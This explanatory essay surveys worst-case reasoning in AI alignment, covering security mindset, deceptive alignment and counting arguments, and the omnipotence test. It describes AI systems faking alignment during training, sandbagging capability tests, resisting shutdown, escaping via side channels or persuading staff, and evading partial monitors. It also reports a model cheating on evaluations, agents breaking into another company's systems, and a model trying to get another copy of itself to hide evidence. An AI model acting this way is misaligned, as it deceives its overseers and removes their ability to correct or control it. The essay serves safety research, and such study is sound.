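# Worst-case thinking in AI alignment: when to assume a superintelligent adversary

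## What does it mean to assume the worst about an AI?

An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its developers or users intend. This definition covers only the system's aims, so both aligned and misaligned systems can be good or bad at their work. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, uses the word in this sense in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, where he also defends comparing a misaligned AI to a bad employee. Researchers have proposed many ways of producing aligned systems, and they often judge a proposal by whether it would hold up against an AI, however capable, that wanted to defeat it.

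Misalignment can be mild. A chatbot that flatters its users because flattery earns good ratings is misaligned, but its developers can notice the habit and retrain it. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano calls the dangerous kind egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He at first described this as an extreme and somewhat strange way for a system to fail, but reworded the sentence after a commenter objected that optimising hard for almost anything produces it by default. He compared it to a malicious file that, once unzipped, makes a computer log its owner's keystrokes. He granted that this may well happen without countermeasures, but correct code should prevent it whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. Egregious misalignment differs more plainly from what the developer wants than most failures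 do, so he thinks a worst-case standard might be achievable for it, even though it would be hopeless for most other faults.

How much harm a misaligned AI could do depends on its ability. Far-superhuman intelligence means ability well beyond the best humans in almost every field, which is much more than a chess program or a system that roughly matches a skilled professional has. In the AXRP interview, Christiano imagines an AI that wants paperclips in a world where humans want to flourish. The future is some compromise between the two, and the more competent the AI is relative to humans, the worse the compromise is for them, until there may be little left but paperclips. Nobody has experience of such a system. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the "first contact problem", since as far as anyone knows, nothing vastly more capable than humans has ever existed in the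 galaxy.

The debate about how far to plan for such an AI goes back about a decade. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), asked whether an AI would still cause no harm if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. The next year he set out the habits of thought behind the question in two fictional dialogues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation he co-founded: MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) and MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). Christiano turned worst-case thinking into a research method in 2021, with the aim of finding algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment. Later that year Buck Shlegeris, of the research group Redwood Research, pointed out that people assume the worst for several different reasons and often confuse them.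 (The phrase "worst-case AI safety" also names work on preventing extreme suffering, as in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, which is a different subject.)

### Threat models

"Assume the worst" is too vague to test anything against. Security engineers make it precise with a threat model, which specifies what an adversary wants, knows and can do, and how much computation it has.

The first MIRI dialogue has a small example. Amber, a philanthropist, believes that nobody can guess the passwords on her system, and Coral, a computer security professional, wants her to replace that belief with plain factual claims. One is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as a random pick from 2^50 (about 1.1 quadrillion) possibilities. Another is that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. Coral breaks this second claim into three more: the system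 rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so 300,000 connections allow about 780 billion tries, and the attacker's chance of success stays below one in a thousand.

Amber's attacker wants to get into an account and knows how the login page works but not the password. It can send only a limited number of guesses over a limited number of connections. This is a bounded adversary, because explicit assumptions limit its capabilities. Without those limits, it would find the password, since 2^50 guesses cover every possibility.

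The same four headings apply to an AI. Its aim might be to gain resources while deceiving its developers. Its knowledge might include how they trained it and how they test it. Its powers are the actions open to it and the quality of the plans it can find and carry out. Its computation is the amount of searching it can do before it acts. For an unlimited adversary, researchers still have to specify the aims and knowledge, but they set no limits on powers or computation, so a defence cannot rely on the AI failing to think of something.

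Cryptographers can protect a message even from an adversary with unlimited computation. In a one-time pad, the sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses the key again. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing from the result except the message's length, however much computation she has. This defense fails under Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, which assumes that the AI has every power and knows every fact, including the key.

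### Worst case, average and quantile

Developers seldom know which adversary they will face, so they also need a rule for scoring a proposal against several possible adversaries. Let S be the set of situations their assumptions allow, p(s) the probability of situation s, and u(x, s) the probability that proposal x succeeds in s.

Worst-case evaluation scores a proposal by its result in the worst situation in S:

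V_worst(x) = min over s in S of u(x, s)

Average-case evaluation weights each result by how likely the situation is:

V_avg(x) = Σ p(s) · u(x, s)

Quantile evaluation lies between the two. One picks a share q, such as 90%, and asks what level of success the proposal reaches or exceeds with at least that probability:

V_q(x) = the largest v for which P[u(x, s) ≥ v] ≥ q

Engineers who run large websites routinely promise to answer 99 requests in 100 within some number of milliseconds, with no guarantee for the remaining one.

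These rules can rank proposals differently. The following table uses invented numbers for a developer who is choosing between two proposals and thinks a weak adversary is most likely.

| | Weak adversary | Strong adversary | Very strong adversary | Average | 90% quantile | 95% quantile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of facing it | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | | | |
| Proposal A succeeds | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.889 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
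| Proposal B succeeds | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A has a higher average than B (0.889 to 0.78) but a lower worst case (0.10 to 0.60). The quantile result favors A for q up to 90% and B above that, because only then does it include the very strong adversary.

The average doesn't show where the risk lies. A fails 11.1% of the time overall, and about four fifths of those failures come from the one adversary in ten that is very strong. Judging by the worst case means ignoring the probabilities, so B would still win if the chance of meeting the very strong adversary were one in a million. People can also disagree about A and B while using the same rule. If the weak adversary stays twice as likely as the strong one, B has the higher average too once the probability of the very strong one passes about 26%. Someone who chooses B may therefore look like a worst-case thinker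 when she is using averages and expects stronger AIs.

Worst-case evaluation can also be used to set a pass threshold. If a developer requires a success probability of 0.75, both proposals pass on average but neither passes in the worst case. Any proposal that passes in the worst case also passes on average, since the minimum of a set of numbers can't exceed their average. Whether any proposal passes in the worst case depends heavily on what S contains. If S includes every logically possible world, no learning algorithm predicts well in the worst case, because every prediction is false in some world. Theorists who want worst-case guarantees for learning usually ask for a weaker guarantee, such as doing nearly as well as the best strategy on a fixed list would have done in hindsight.

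Averages are also misleading when something is searching for failures. Coral asks Amber to imagine a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 different inputs. Say that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, and that a billion inputs arrive every second. If they arrive at random, the program will not receive a bad one before the end of the universe, and its average score will be nearly perfect. An intelligent attacker who understands the program may find a bad input anyway. The probabilities p(s) were right for random inputs, but the attacker makes the bad inputs far more likely. Coral adds that any process that systematically selects for rare states has the same effect, hostile or not. An AI that searches through a huge number of plans for the one with the highest score is such a process.

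### Security mindset

The security technologist Bruce Schneier used the term "security mindset" for the habit of looking at a system and seeing how it could fail. Yudkowsky divides it into two skills. In the easier one, which he calls ordinary paranoia, a programmer imagines attacks, however odd, and blocks each of them. The harder one is looking for mistakes in one's own assumptions.

Password storage is another example of the difference. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read the file of stored passwords, so she hides it in a protected part of the disk, encrypts it, and hides the key somewhere else. She could hide seven keys in seven places, but an attacker who has found a way to read the first two can probably read the whole disk, so the later keys add very little security. The better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy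 to compute from the password but infeasible to reverse. At each login the computer hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash, so an attacker who reads the file still can't log in.

Hashing removes an assumption ("nobody can read this file") from the argument that the system is safe. Coral calls that argument a safety story and wants it to rest on as few assumptions as possible, though she concedes that two true assumptions are better than one false one. She would still protect the file in case the hash turns out to be breakable, but as a second line of defence, since the hash should be enough by itself.

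In an aside from the dialogue, Yudkowsky applies this to AI. He had once discussed how to stop a self-improving system from advancing too far overnight with no human watching, and the other person replied that such rapid progress seemed unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess the speed. If the system measures its own improvement and suspends itself beyond a set amount until a programmer has checked it, the design is safe at any speed, provided that it works as intended. That is a big condition, because nobody knows how to write the equivalent of the password hash for present-day AI. The example still shows that some assumptions about an AI's limits are avoidable, and that a designer can look for them before asking how probable they are.

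All this slows development and limits what a system can do, as the second MIRI dialogue illustrates. Amber has invested in a company that builds drones to trade goods in poor countries, and she hopes to add security later. Coral replies that a secure version of such a novel system will take at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less, and she calls that optimistic. The secure version will also do less. She estimates that OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, cannot do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does. Half measures would hardly help. If the odds against the drone project are a million to one, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, and the chance of success would still round to zero. Yudkowsky gives these figures through a character and offers no data for them, so they show little more than how large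 he thinks the burden is. Coral does allow exceptions. She thinks it sensible to fix faults as they turn up in software that handles no money or valuable data and can injure nobody, and for a simple system, she thinks competent ordinary paranoia with standard tools may be good enough.

### Degrees of severity

People who say that they assume the worst can thus mean quite different things. In the comments on *My research methodology*, a commenter arranged the possible attitudes to an alignment scheme in five steps, according to what it takes to satisfy the person judging it:

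1. **Naive alignment.** There is a story about how the scheme works. The commenter expected many AI companies to stop here.
2. **Typical-case alignment.** After a hard search for ways the scheme could fail, failure still does not look like the most likely outcome. The commenter expected this of the better companies, with large and respected safety teams.
3. **Worst-case alignment.** After a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible way for the scheme to fail.
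4. **Ordinary paranoia.** Nobody can think of any logically and physically possible way for it to fail.
5. **Security mindset.** In addition, someone can write out an argument that the scheme will not fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true and that make no mention of what anyone wants.

Typical-case alignment is a lenient standard, since a scheme with a 40% chance of catastrophe could meet it. Worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia both use the minimum, V_worst, over a set of situations S. They differ only in that S includes plausible situations for worst-case alignment and all possible ones for ordinary paranoia. The commenter's labels do not quite match Yudkowsky's. In his dialogues, an ordinary paranoid deals with the attacks that seem most likely and may ignore an unlikely one, which is much less than ruling out everything possible.

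The commenter placed Christiano at worst-case alignment and asked him what counts as plausible. Christiano answered that he did not see much difference between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia. He wrote that plausibility is a matter of degree and needs no firm line, because the most plausible remaining failure should become less and less plausible as the work goes on, until it is obviously absurd. He regarded security mindset as a further step in the same direction, where a researcher who has searched for failure stories for a long time without success can ask why they seem impossible and try to write that down as an argument. But the further the work went in this direction, the more he expected it to rely on experiments instead of theory.

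## What reasons are there for assuming the worst?

Buck Shlegeris wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* in December 2021, shortly after he caught himself running two different arguments together. The post lists six reasons for assuming that something will go as badly as it can:

- An adversary is looking for the failure.
- Most of the available options are bad, so even a blind choice will probably go wrong.
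- A researcher wants a solution general enough to work in any situation.
- Effort makes the most difference in worlds that are worse than expected.
- Many small risks add up.
- People are usually too optimistic about their plans.

One reviewer complained that nothing tied the list together. Mary Phuong, who had commented on the draft, suggested a helpful distinction between when people should believe that things will go badly and when they should choose to work on the worlds where things do. If a colleague shows that a scenario is far-fetched, she has refuted anyone who believed it was likely, but someone who chose to work on it as a problem can agree with her and continue.

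The adversary, the mostly bad options and the over-optimism are all reasons to believe the worst-case assumption. Generality and marginal impact are reasons for choosing which problem to work on, and the small risks are partly a reason of each kind.

### Selection by an adversary and selection by chance

Suppose that one in a million of the actions open to an AI would be disastrous. If the AI takes 1,000 actions at random, the probability that at least one of them is disastrous is

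1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000 ≈ 0.001

Now suppose that the AI is misaligned and looks through 10 million candidate actions before it takes one. It recognises a disastrous action when it comes across one, and prefers it. The probability that it finds one is

1 − (1 − 10^-6)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

Disastrous actions are just as rare as before. A safety team that makes them ten times rarer still has done a lot about the first risk and much less about the second:

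| Share of actions that are disastrous | 1,000 random actions | Search through 10 million | Search through 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.99995 | almost 1 |
| 1 in 10 million (90% removed) | 0.0001 | 0.63 | 0.99995 |
| 1 in 10 billion (99.99% removed) | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Removing 90% of the bad actions cuts the risk from random actions tenfold, but the searching AI still finds a bad action with probability 0.63. If it searches ten times longer, that probability returns to 0.99995. The team would have to remove 99.99% of the bad actions to make a search through 10 million candidates as safe as the 1,000 random actions were originally.

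The calculation simplifies by treating the candidates as independent draws. Real flaws come in families, and a good fix can remove a whole family. If no flaws remain, more searching gains the AI nothing. Coral, the security professional in MIRI's dialogues, says that if a system has no ways to misbehave, it doesn't matter if its designer has an IQ of 140 and the attacker 160.

Shlegeris accepts worst-case thinking in this situation. He imagines ten smart people checking an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden catches, and expects the AI to find something harmful that they miss. He gives less weight than Yudkowsky does to the possibility of an AI escaping during training using novel physics, but he agrees that the rarity of disastrous actions is not reassuring. When someone calls such an action far-fetched, the right reply is that it would be unusual among all possible actions, but a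 powerful process is selecting for actions like it. The critic then has to show that nothing is selecting for such actions, that they don't exist, or that they are too hard for the adversary to find.

As Coral pointed out, a selection process can have this effect without being hostile. Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) illustrates this with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single number has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4 (Garrabrant gives about 0.006%, which also covers numbers below −4). But the largest of a million such numbers almost certainly exceeds 4.

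His other example shows that a small error in a search's target matters more when the search is stronger. If you generate ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and pick the one furthest from 0.499, the result will be near 0 or near 1 with roughly equal probability. Replacing 0.499 with 0.501 hardly changes those odds. With a million numbers, that same change of 0.002 almost certainly moves the result from close to 1 to close to 0.

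Garrabrant concludes that the difference between 99.99% and 100%, which scientists can usually ignore, matters a great deal when something is optimising hard. He wants researchers to understand AI systems about as deeply as engineers understand steam engines. He does not ask for certainty that an AI is safe, which he calls an impossibly high standard. Some readers were less worried, because people optimise against each other all the time and mostly keep each other in check without understanding how brains work. That is a fair point about adversaries of similar ability, but it gives little reason to be less worried about an AI that can search through far more options than the people checking it.

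### The training process is not an adversary

Developers train most AI models by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, each meant to reduce its errors on some examples. In effect, this picks one model out of an enormous number of possible ones. Gradient descent does not search for a misaligned model, though a misaligned AI would search for flaws in its developers' defences. Shlegeris thinks researchers often confuse the way training selects a model with the way such an AI would select flaws, and a mistake of this sort prompted his post.

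Different reasons for assuming the worst call for different measures of progress. Blocking some of the strategies that a misaligned AI could use to get through training achieves little if others remain, since the AI will use one of those. With gradient descent, progress means making dangerous models less common among those it might produce, since a dangerous model can do harm only if training produces it. If half of the possible models were aligned, there would be a 50% chance of getting an aligned one.

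Suppose that training has a 10% chance of producing a misaligned model, and that any such model then searches through 10 million actions, one in a million of which is disastrous. The risk of disaster is almost exactly 10%. Removing 90% of the disastrous actions reduces the risk to 6.3%, while making misaligned models ten times rarer reduces it to 1%. A researcher who assumed the worst about both the training and the search would miss the value of the second improvement, because training could still produce a misaligned model.

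The chance stage could become more dangerous than this in two ways. First, a misaligned model might appear partway through training and try to influence the rest of it, for example by performing badly whenever its aims change. Second, a commenter on the post pointed out that developers may keep training new models until one is dangerous, which would raise the risk even if no model tried to influence its training. If each training run has an independent 1% chance of producing a dangerous model, the probability of getting at least one is 0.63 after 100 runs and 0.993 after 500.

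### The counting argument

A separate question is whether most of the models that training could produce are bad. Shlegeris cites *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) as an example of the view that they are. The paper discusses trained models that search for actions scoring well on some internal objective, which it calls mesa-optimisers. A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the base objective, which the training process rewards.

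Such a model might still behave well in training. In their toy example, a robot on a small grid has five episodes, and the training process can modify it only after the first two. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the robot's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three episodes. This strategy is called deceptive alignment, and it requires a model that has an objective extending beyond the next update, roughly understands what training selects for, and expects the threat of modification to end.

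Hubinger and colleagues argue that there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment, in which the model really has the base objective. The argument goes as follows:

1. A model that meets the three conditions has a reason to find out what the base objective is, so that it can avoid modification.
2. Once it knows, it behaves as training rewards. Its own objective no longer affects its behaviour much, so training puts little pressure on that objective and it tends to stay as it is.
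3. Most objectives that fit the training data differ from the base objective. If pressing a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else does, a model that wants button presses and a model that wants light will behave in the same way.
4. The objective that stays in place is therefore probably a wrong one.

They also give counterarguments. A deceptive model has to spend computation on looking for chances to defect, which leaves less for the task. Training that penalises slow computation would therefore favour a model that has the right objective, though the extra computation might be small on a hard task. A deceptive model can also be simpler to describe, because it can look up details of the base objective in its surroundings instead of storing them. They call the analysis speculative.

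Someone who relies on this argument can't point to an adversary when critics call their assumption far-fetched. Shlegeris says they have to reply that the situation really is about as bad as they claim, and then argue about what the distribution looks like.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) disputed a later version of the counting argument, from Joe Carlsmith's long report on whether AIs will scheme against their developers. In that version, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific one. There are therefore "more" schemers, and other things being equal, training should produce one.

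Belrose and Pope construct a parallel argument with a false conclusion. A network that adds two four-digit numbers has 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on only 992 of those pairs. There are 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions that get all 992 right, and nearly all of them give nonsense on the remaining pairs. Counting these functions would suggest that training produces a network that memorises its examples and cannot add, but networks trained on this task do learn to add.

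Networks can represent functions that fit the training examples but fail on others. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this. The parameters of these networks were often close to those of good ones. Ordinary training ended at a network with 98.5% accuracy on new examples, surrounded by others that scored below 53% on a task where guessing gives 50%. Gradient descent evidently does not choose at random among the functions that fit the data.

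According to Belrose and Pope, the larger mistake is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a later essay on the same dispute, explains this with Bertrand's paradox. If an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circumference, the probability that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one picks the chord. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. The phrase "a random AI goal" is ambiguous in the same way, because it doesn't specify how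 the goal is picked.

These replies refute anyone who treats the count as a probability, but they don't show that the count is worthless. A commenter on the later essay argued that friendly goals would be a tiny share of the possible goals under almost any reasonable measure, unless the measure was built to favor them. The essay's author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs again and again because it selected for them. But the author agreed that counting provides some evidence, and that it provides less the further the count is from how training works.

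The addition example is also limited, because it shows only that training favours networks that perform well on new examples of the same task. A deceptively aligned model would also perform well on those to avoid being modified, so its test score can't distinguish it from an aligned one. Defenders of counting add that researchers worked for years to overcome overfitting and have no comparable record with scheming. The count makes it reasonable to ask what, if anything, in training favours the intended goal over its many rivals, but by itself it is a poor reason to expect the worst.

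### Do current systems already search for flaws?

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a full day.

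The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task did not allow. In some runs it got at hidden tests or hidden answers instead of solving the problem. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. The estimate depends heavily on how one scores those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
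|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs, for instance, removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

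A month later, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

This is good evidence that optimisation finds flaws, including ones that the designers of a test did not know about. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would plan against its developers over a long period. A model that cheats to get a high score is doing what Garrabrant described, and it need not have any further aim. However, METR also noted attempts at concealment, including incidents reported by OpenAI in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

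METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Developers who train away all the misbehaviour they can see may be selecting for hidden misbehaviour. This selection doesn't require an adversarial model either, though it could produce one.

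### Many small risks, and plans that go wrong

Shlegeris uses the name "Murphyjitsu" for dealing with a large number of individually unlikely failures. His example is a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and corrupts it. He doesn't think this is very likely, but he guesses that about 100 other scenarios are equally plausible. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 9.5%. If each has a 1% chance, it is 63%.

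A commenter who had worked at a mortgage startup described the same problem in software. The company's application depended on a dozen outside services and was often down, even though each service worked at least 95% of the time. If twelve independent services each work 95% of the time, all twelve are working at once only 54% of the time.

The reply to someone who calls the terrorist far-fetched is that he probably won't turn up, but preventing this and many similar problems is still worth somebody's time. Another commenter noted that a disgruntled employee, a software bug or an intern's mistake could corrupt the data in much the same way. One precaution, such as checking the labels independently, might therefore deal with several of these problems at once. The argument doesn't require an intelligent adversary, and it supports broad, ordinary care more than preparation for one extreme case.

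Ryan Greenblatt contributed the last reason on the list, the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to expect their plans to go better than they do. Shlegeris gives no reply to accompany it. The natural reply would be that the critic's sense of what is far-fetched is also over-optimistic, so everyone should move their estimates towards failure. How far to move them depends on how badly similar plans have gone. A team whose projects usually take twice as long as expected should double its estimates, but that record gives it no reason to plan for a project that never ends.

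### Solving the general problem

A researcher can also assume the worst without believing it. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Shlegeris gives two examples from alignment. Researchers look for methods that would let a careful developer stay competitive with careless ones, even though they expect at least some useful international coordination. When they try to train a model against situations in which it would misbehave, they may assume they have no tools for seeing what happens inside it, though they expect to have some, because they want a method that works without them.

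Such a method also meets Coral's demand for a safety story with as few assumptions as possible. If an argument needs ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

A researcher whose assumptions are called far-fetched can agree, but reply that a solution to the hard version will work whatever the facts turn out to be, and that nobody has yet convinced her that the hard version is impossible. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on robust learning, disputed the last point in a comment on the post. He expects that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible, and that many assumptions based on experiments will hold for much more advanced AI. If he is right, the researcher gives up a useful partial solution to look for a general one that doesn't exist.

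### Working where effort makes the most difference

The remaining reason depends on how success responds to effort. Let a be the amount of progress in alignment and d the difficulty of the problem, measured on the same scale. Neither is known exactly, but suppose that the probability of success P is a logistic function of the gap between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

The odds of success, P/(1 − P), are then e^(a − d), so each unit of progress multiplies the odds by the same factor. The gain in probability from a little more progress is the derivative of P with respect to a:

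dP/da = e^−(a − d) / (1 + e^−(a − d))² = P(1 − P)

This is 0.25 when P is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%, and 0.0099 when it is 1% or 99%. A little progress therefore adds about 25 times as much to the probability of success when P is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%.

This is why Coral, in MIRI's second dialogue, thought that multiplying the drone project's odds of success by five would hardly help it. The project's chance of success would rise by only 0.0004 percentage points, while the same improvement would raise the chance of a project with even odds from 50% to 83%.

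A researcher should also weigh how likely each world is. Suppose an optimist thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy, with P at 99%, and a 20% chance that it is hard, with P at 50%. A unit of progress that helps only in the easy world is worth 0.8 × 0.0099, or about 0.008, while one that helps only in the hard world is worth 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. She should work on the hard world even though she thinks it is unlikely, and the same would be true at any probability above about 4%. If someone calls the hard world far-fetched, she can agree that it is worse than she expects and explain that she can do the most good there.

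This justifies pessimistic assumptions only for optimists. Shlegeris notes that many prominent alignment researchers put the chance of catastrophe well below 50%, which is why they often study scenarios that are worse than they expect. A pessimist should look for scenarios that are better than she expects. Even for an optimist, the argument doesn't justify preparing for the worst possible scenario. If she has a 1% chance of success against an unlimited adversary, the formula implies that she should prepare for a weaker one.

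The 50% figure also depends on the choice of a logistic curve and on the assumption that a year's work produces the same progress in every world. Steinhardt objected to how Shlegeris used the figure. He wrote that if everyone is already working on worlds with a 50% chance of catastrophe and nobody on those with a 90% chance, a newcomer should probably choose the neglected ones. He also thought the problem might be more tractable in worlds where the chance is 10%. Under the formula, work in a 10% world would have to produce about 2.8 times as much progress per year to be as valuable as work in a 50% world, which is quite possible if researchers there can test their ideas on existing models. He also expected many ideas, skills and organisations to be useful in several worlds, so a researcher need not choose just one.

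Another commenter pointed out that some catastrophes are much worse than others, and that a researcher should weight her efforts accordingly. This could justify working even on a nearly hopeless world. If P is 1%, failure in that world would have to be about 25 times as bad as in the evenly balanced world to justify the same effort.

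## Should an AI be safe even if it became all-powerful?

A researcher can have good reasons to assume a capable adversary without assuming an all-powerful one. Yudkowsky's omnipotence test assumes one anyway, but the reason for the test doesn't depend on omnipotence being likely. If an AI would do harm once it knew everything and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it, then only ignorance and weakness are holding it back. Yudkowsky asks why its developer didn't write a different program.

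The AI doesn't have to do anything useful with its new powers to pass. It can also fail safely, for instance by noticing that something strange has happened and suspending itself. The argument for holding an AI to this standard has three steps:

1. Nobody can be very confident about the upper limit of an advanced AI's power, or about how quickly it could act.
2. If a design would do harm given more knowledge or power, it already contains a general flaw, which the extreme case exposes.
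3. An argument that the AI is safe should therefore not rest on guesses about what it can't find out or can't do.

Yudkowsky illustrates the second step with a rocket. Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash its software and make the engines explode. Its engineers would look for the mistake even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years. Correct software never blows up the rocket, wherever the planets are, so they would conclude that the code handles some general case wrongly. In this analogy, the planetary alignment stands for an AI becoming omnipotent. Yudkowsky isn't predicting that any AI will be omnipotent, so the physical limits on real AIs don't rebut the test.

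Yudkowsky's self-suspending AI, described earlier, is one application, because its safety doesn't depend on programmers noticing a sudden gain in capability in time to stop the AI. He applies similar reasoning to an AI's plans. A developer who lists forbidden plans must anticipate every bad one, and a stronger AI will have more bad plans available. If she instead lists a narrow range of permitted plans, new ones stay forbidden until someone adds them to the list.

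### Aims first, barriers second

Under Yudkowsky's closely related non-adversarial principle, an AI should be designed so that it and its operators never come into conflict. If the AI has an off-switch, its developers should first ask how to make it want the switch to exist, and only later how to stop it from disabling the switch.

Suppose developers want to keep an AI off the internet. If the AI is looking for a way on, blocking its routes works only if they have thought of all of them. It might send radio signals by varying how it uses its memory, or talk an employee into helping, and those are only the tricks people have already imagined. Even if the AI finds no way on, the developers have used computing power to search for ways to defeat them.

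Developers should still cut the connection, just as nuclear power stations have concrete containment buildings even though nobody intends the core to melt. Yudkowsky proposes that developers first assume every barrier will fail, and design an AI that stays harmless anyway. They then assume that this design has failed too, and add barriers that could prevent a catastrophe if the AI's powers are realistic. If the AI ever tries to escape, they should be astonished, and find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

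Nobody knows how to build an AI that would be safe even if it became all-powerful. An AI that searches widely for ways to fetch coffee will, if it is clever enough, also look for ways to stop people switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee when it's off. Many different goals give an AI the same reasons to stay switched on and gain resources, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. If the developers forbid one way of resisting shutdown, the AI tends to find the most similar way that they didn't forbid, its "nearest unblocked strategy". Yudkowsky himself calls implementing the principle a major open problem.

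### Robustness to scale

In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) sets the less extreme requirement that a proposal keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the AI's capabilities change. He distinguishes three kinds of robustness.

A proposal is robust to scaling up if it doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. One way to check is to imagine that the AI maximised whatever it is optimising for. A proposal can fail this check if the developers expect the AI to do a task in a particular way, but a cleverer AI finds a disastrous way they never considered. It can also fail if they add restrictions meant to make the AI's best option harmless, but a stronger AI gets round them.

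Robustness to scaling down concerns an AI that is weaker than its design requires. Garrabrant's example is an AI that predicts what people would approve of and acts on the predictions. If the predictions are perfect, it does only what people would approve of, but errors can multiply when the design stacks many predicted people. The omnipotence test can't reveal this fault because it assumes the AI has perfect knowledge, so a design could pass the test and still fail at every level of ability that a real AI will have.

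Robustness to relative scale matters when one part of a system checks another. For example, one part might suggest plans while another looks for problems in them. If the suggester becomes much stronger than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

Researchers disagree about the second and third kinds. Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) says its author had missed the value of the second kind until recently. One commenter on Garrabrant's post was less interested in the second kind, because developers can often measure whether a component is much more capable than it needs to be. He also thought they would often have good evidence about relative abilities. His own scheme assumed that one more training update doesn't make a model much stronger. He expected this to be true, and it is a reasonable assumption as long as improvement is gradual.

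Garrabrant worries about any proposal that is not strongly robust, partly because he thinks AI is early on its growth curve and could improve a lot very quickly. Yudkowsky's test doesn't depend on this forecast. But Garrabrant also grants that robustness is very difficult to achieve. Developers may have to rely on systems that lack it and be careful not to push them too far. If so, they should at least know that they are doing this.

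### Can developers know what an AI is unable to do?

The first step of Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for a superintelligence. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith sees superhuman strategies as the main difficulty, meaning strategies that people could not have thought of in advance or cannot recognise while the AI is carrying them out. An overseer that did recognise them might be too expensive to run on every action. If it checks a random 10% of actions and the AI needs only three actions to succeed, there is a 73% chance that it checks none of the three. The overseer might also react too slowly.

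Measuring an AI's abilities helps, but the AI can deliberately do badly on the tests. Developers can keep some abilities out of a weaker system, but a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Even agents well short of superintelligence have surprised their developers, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

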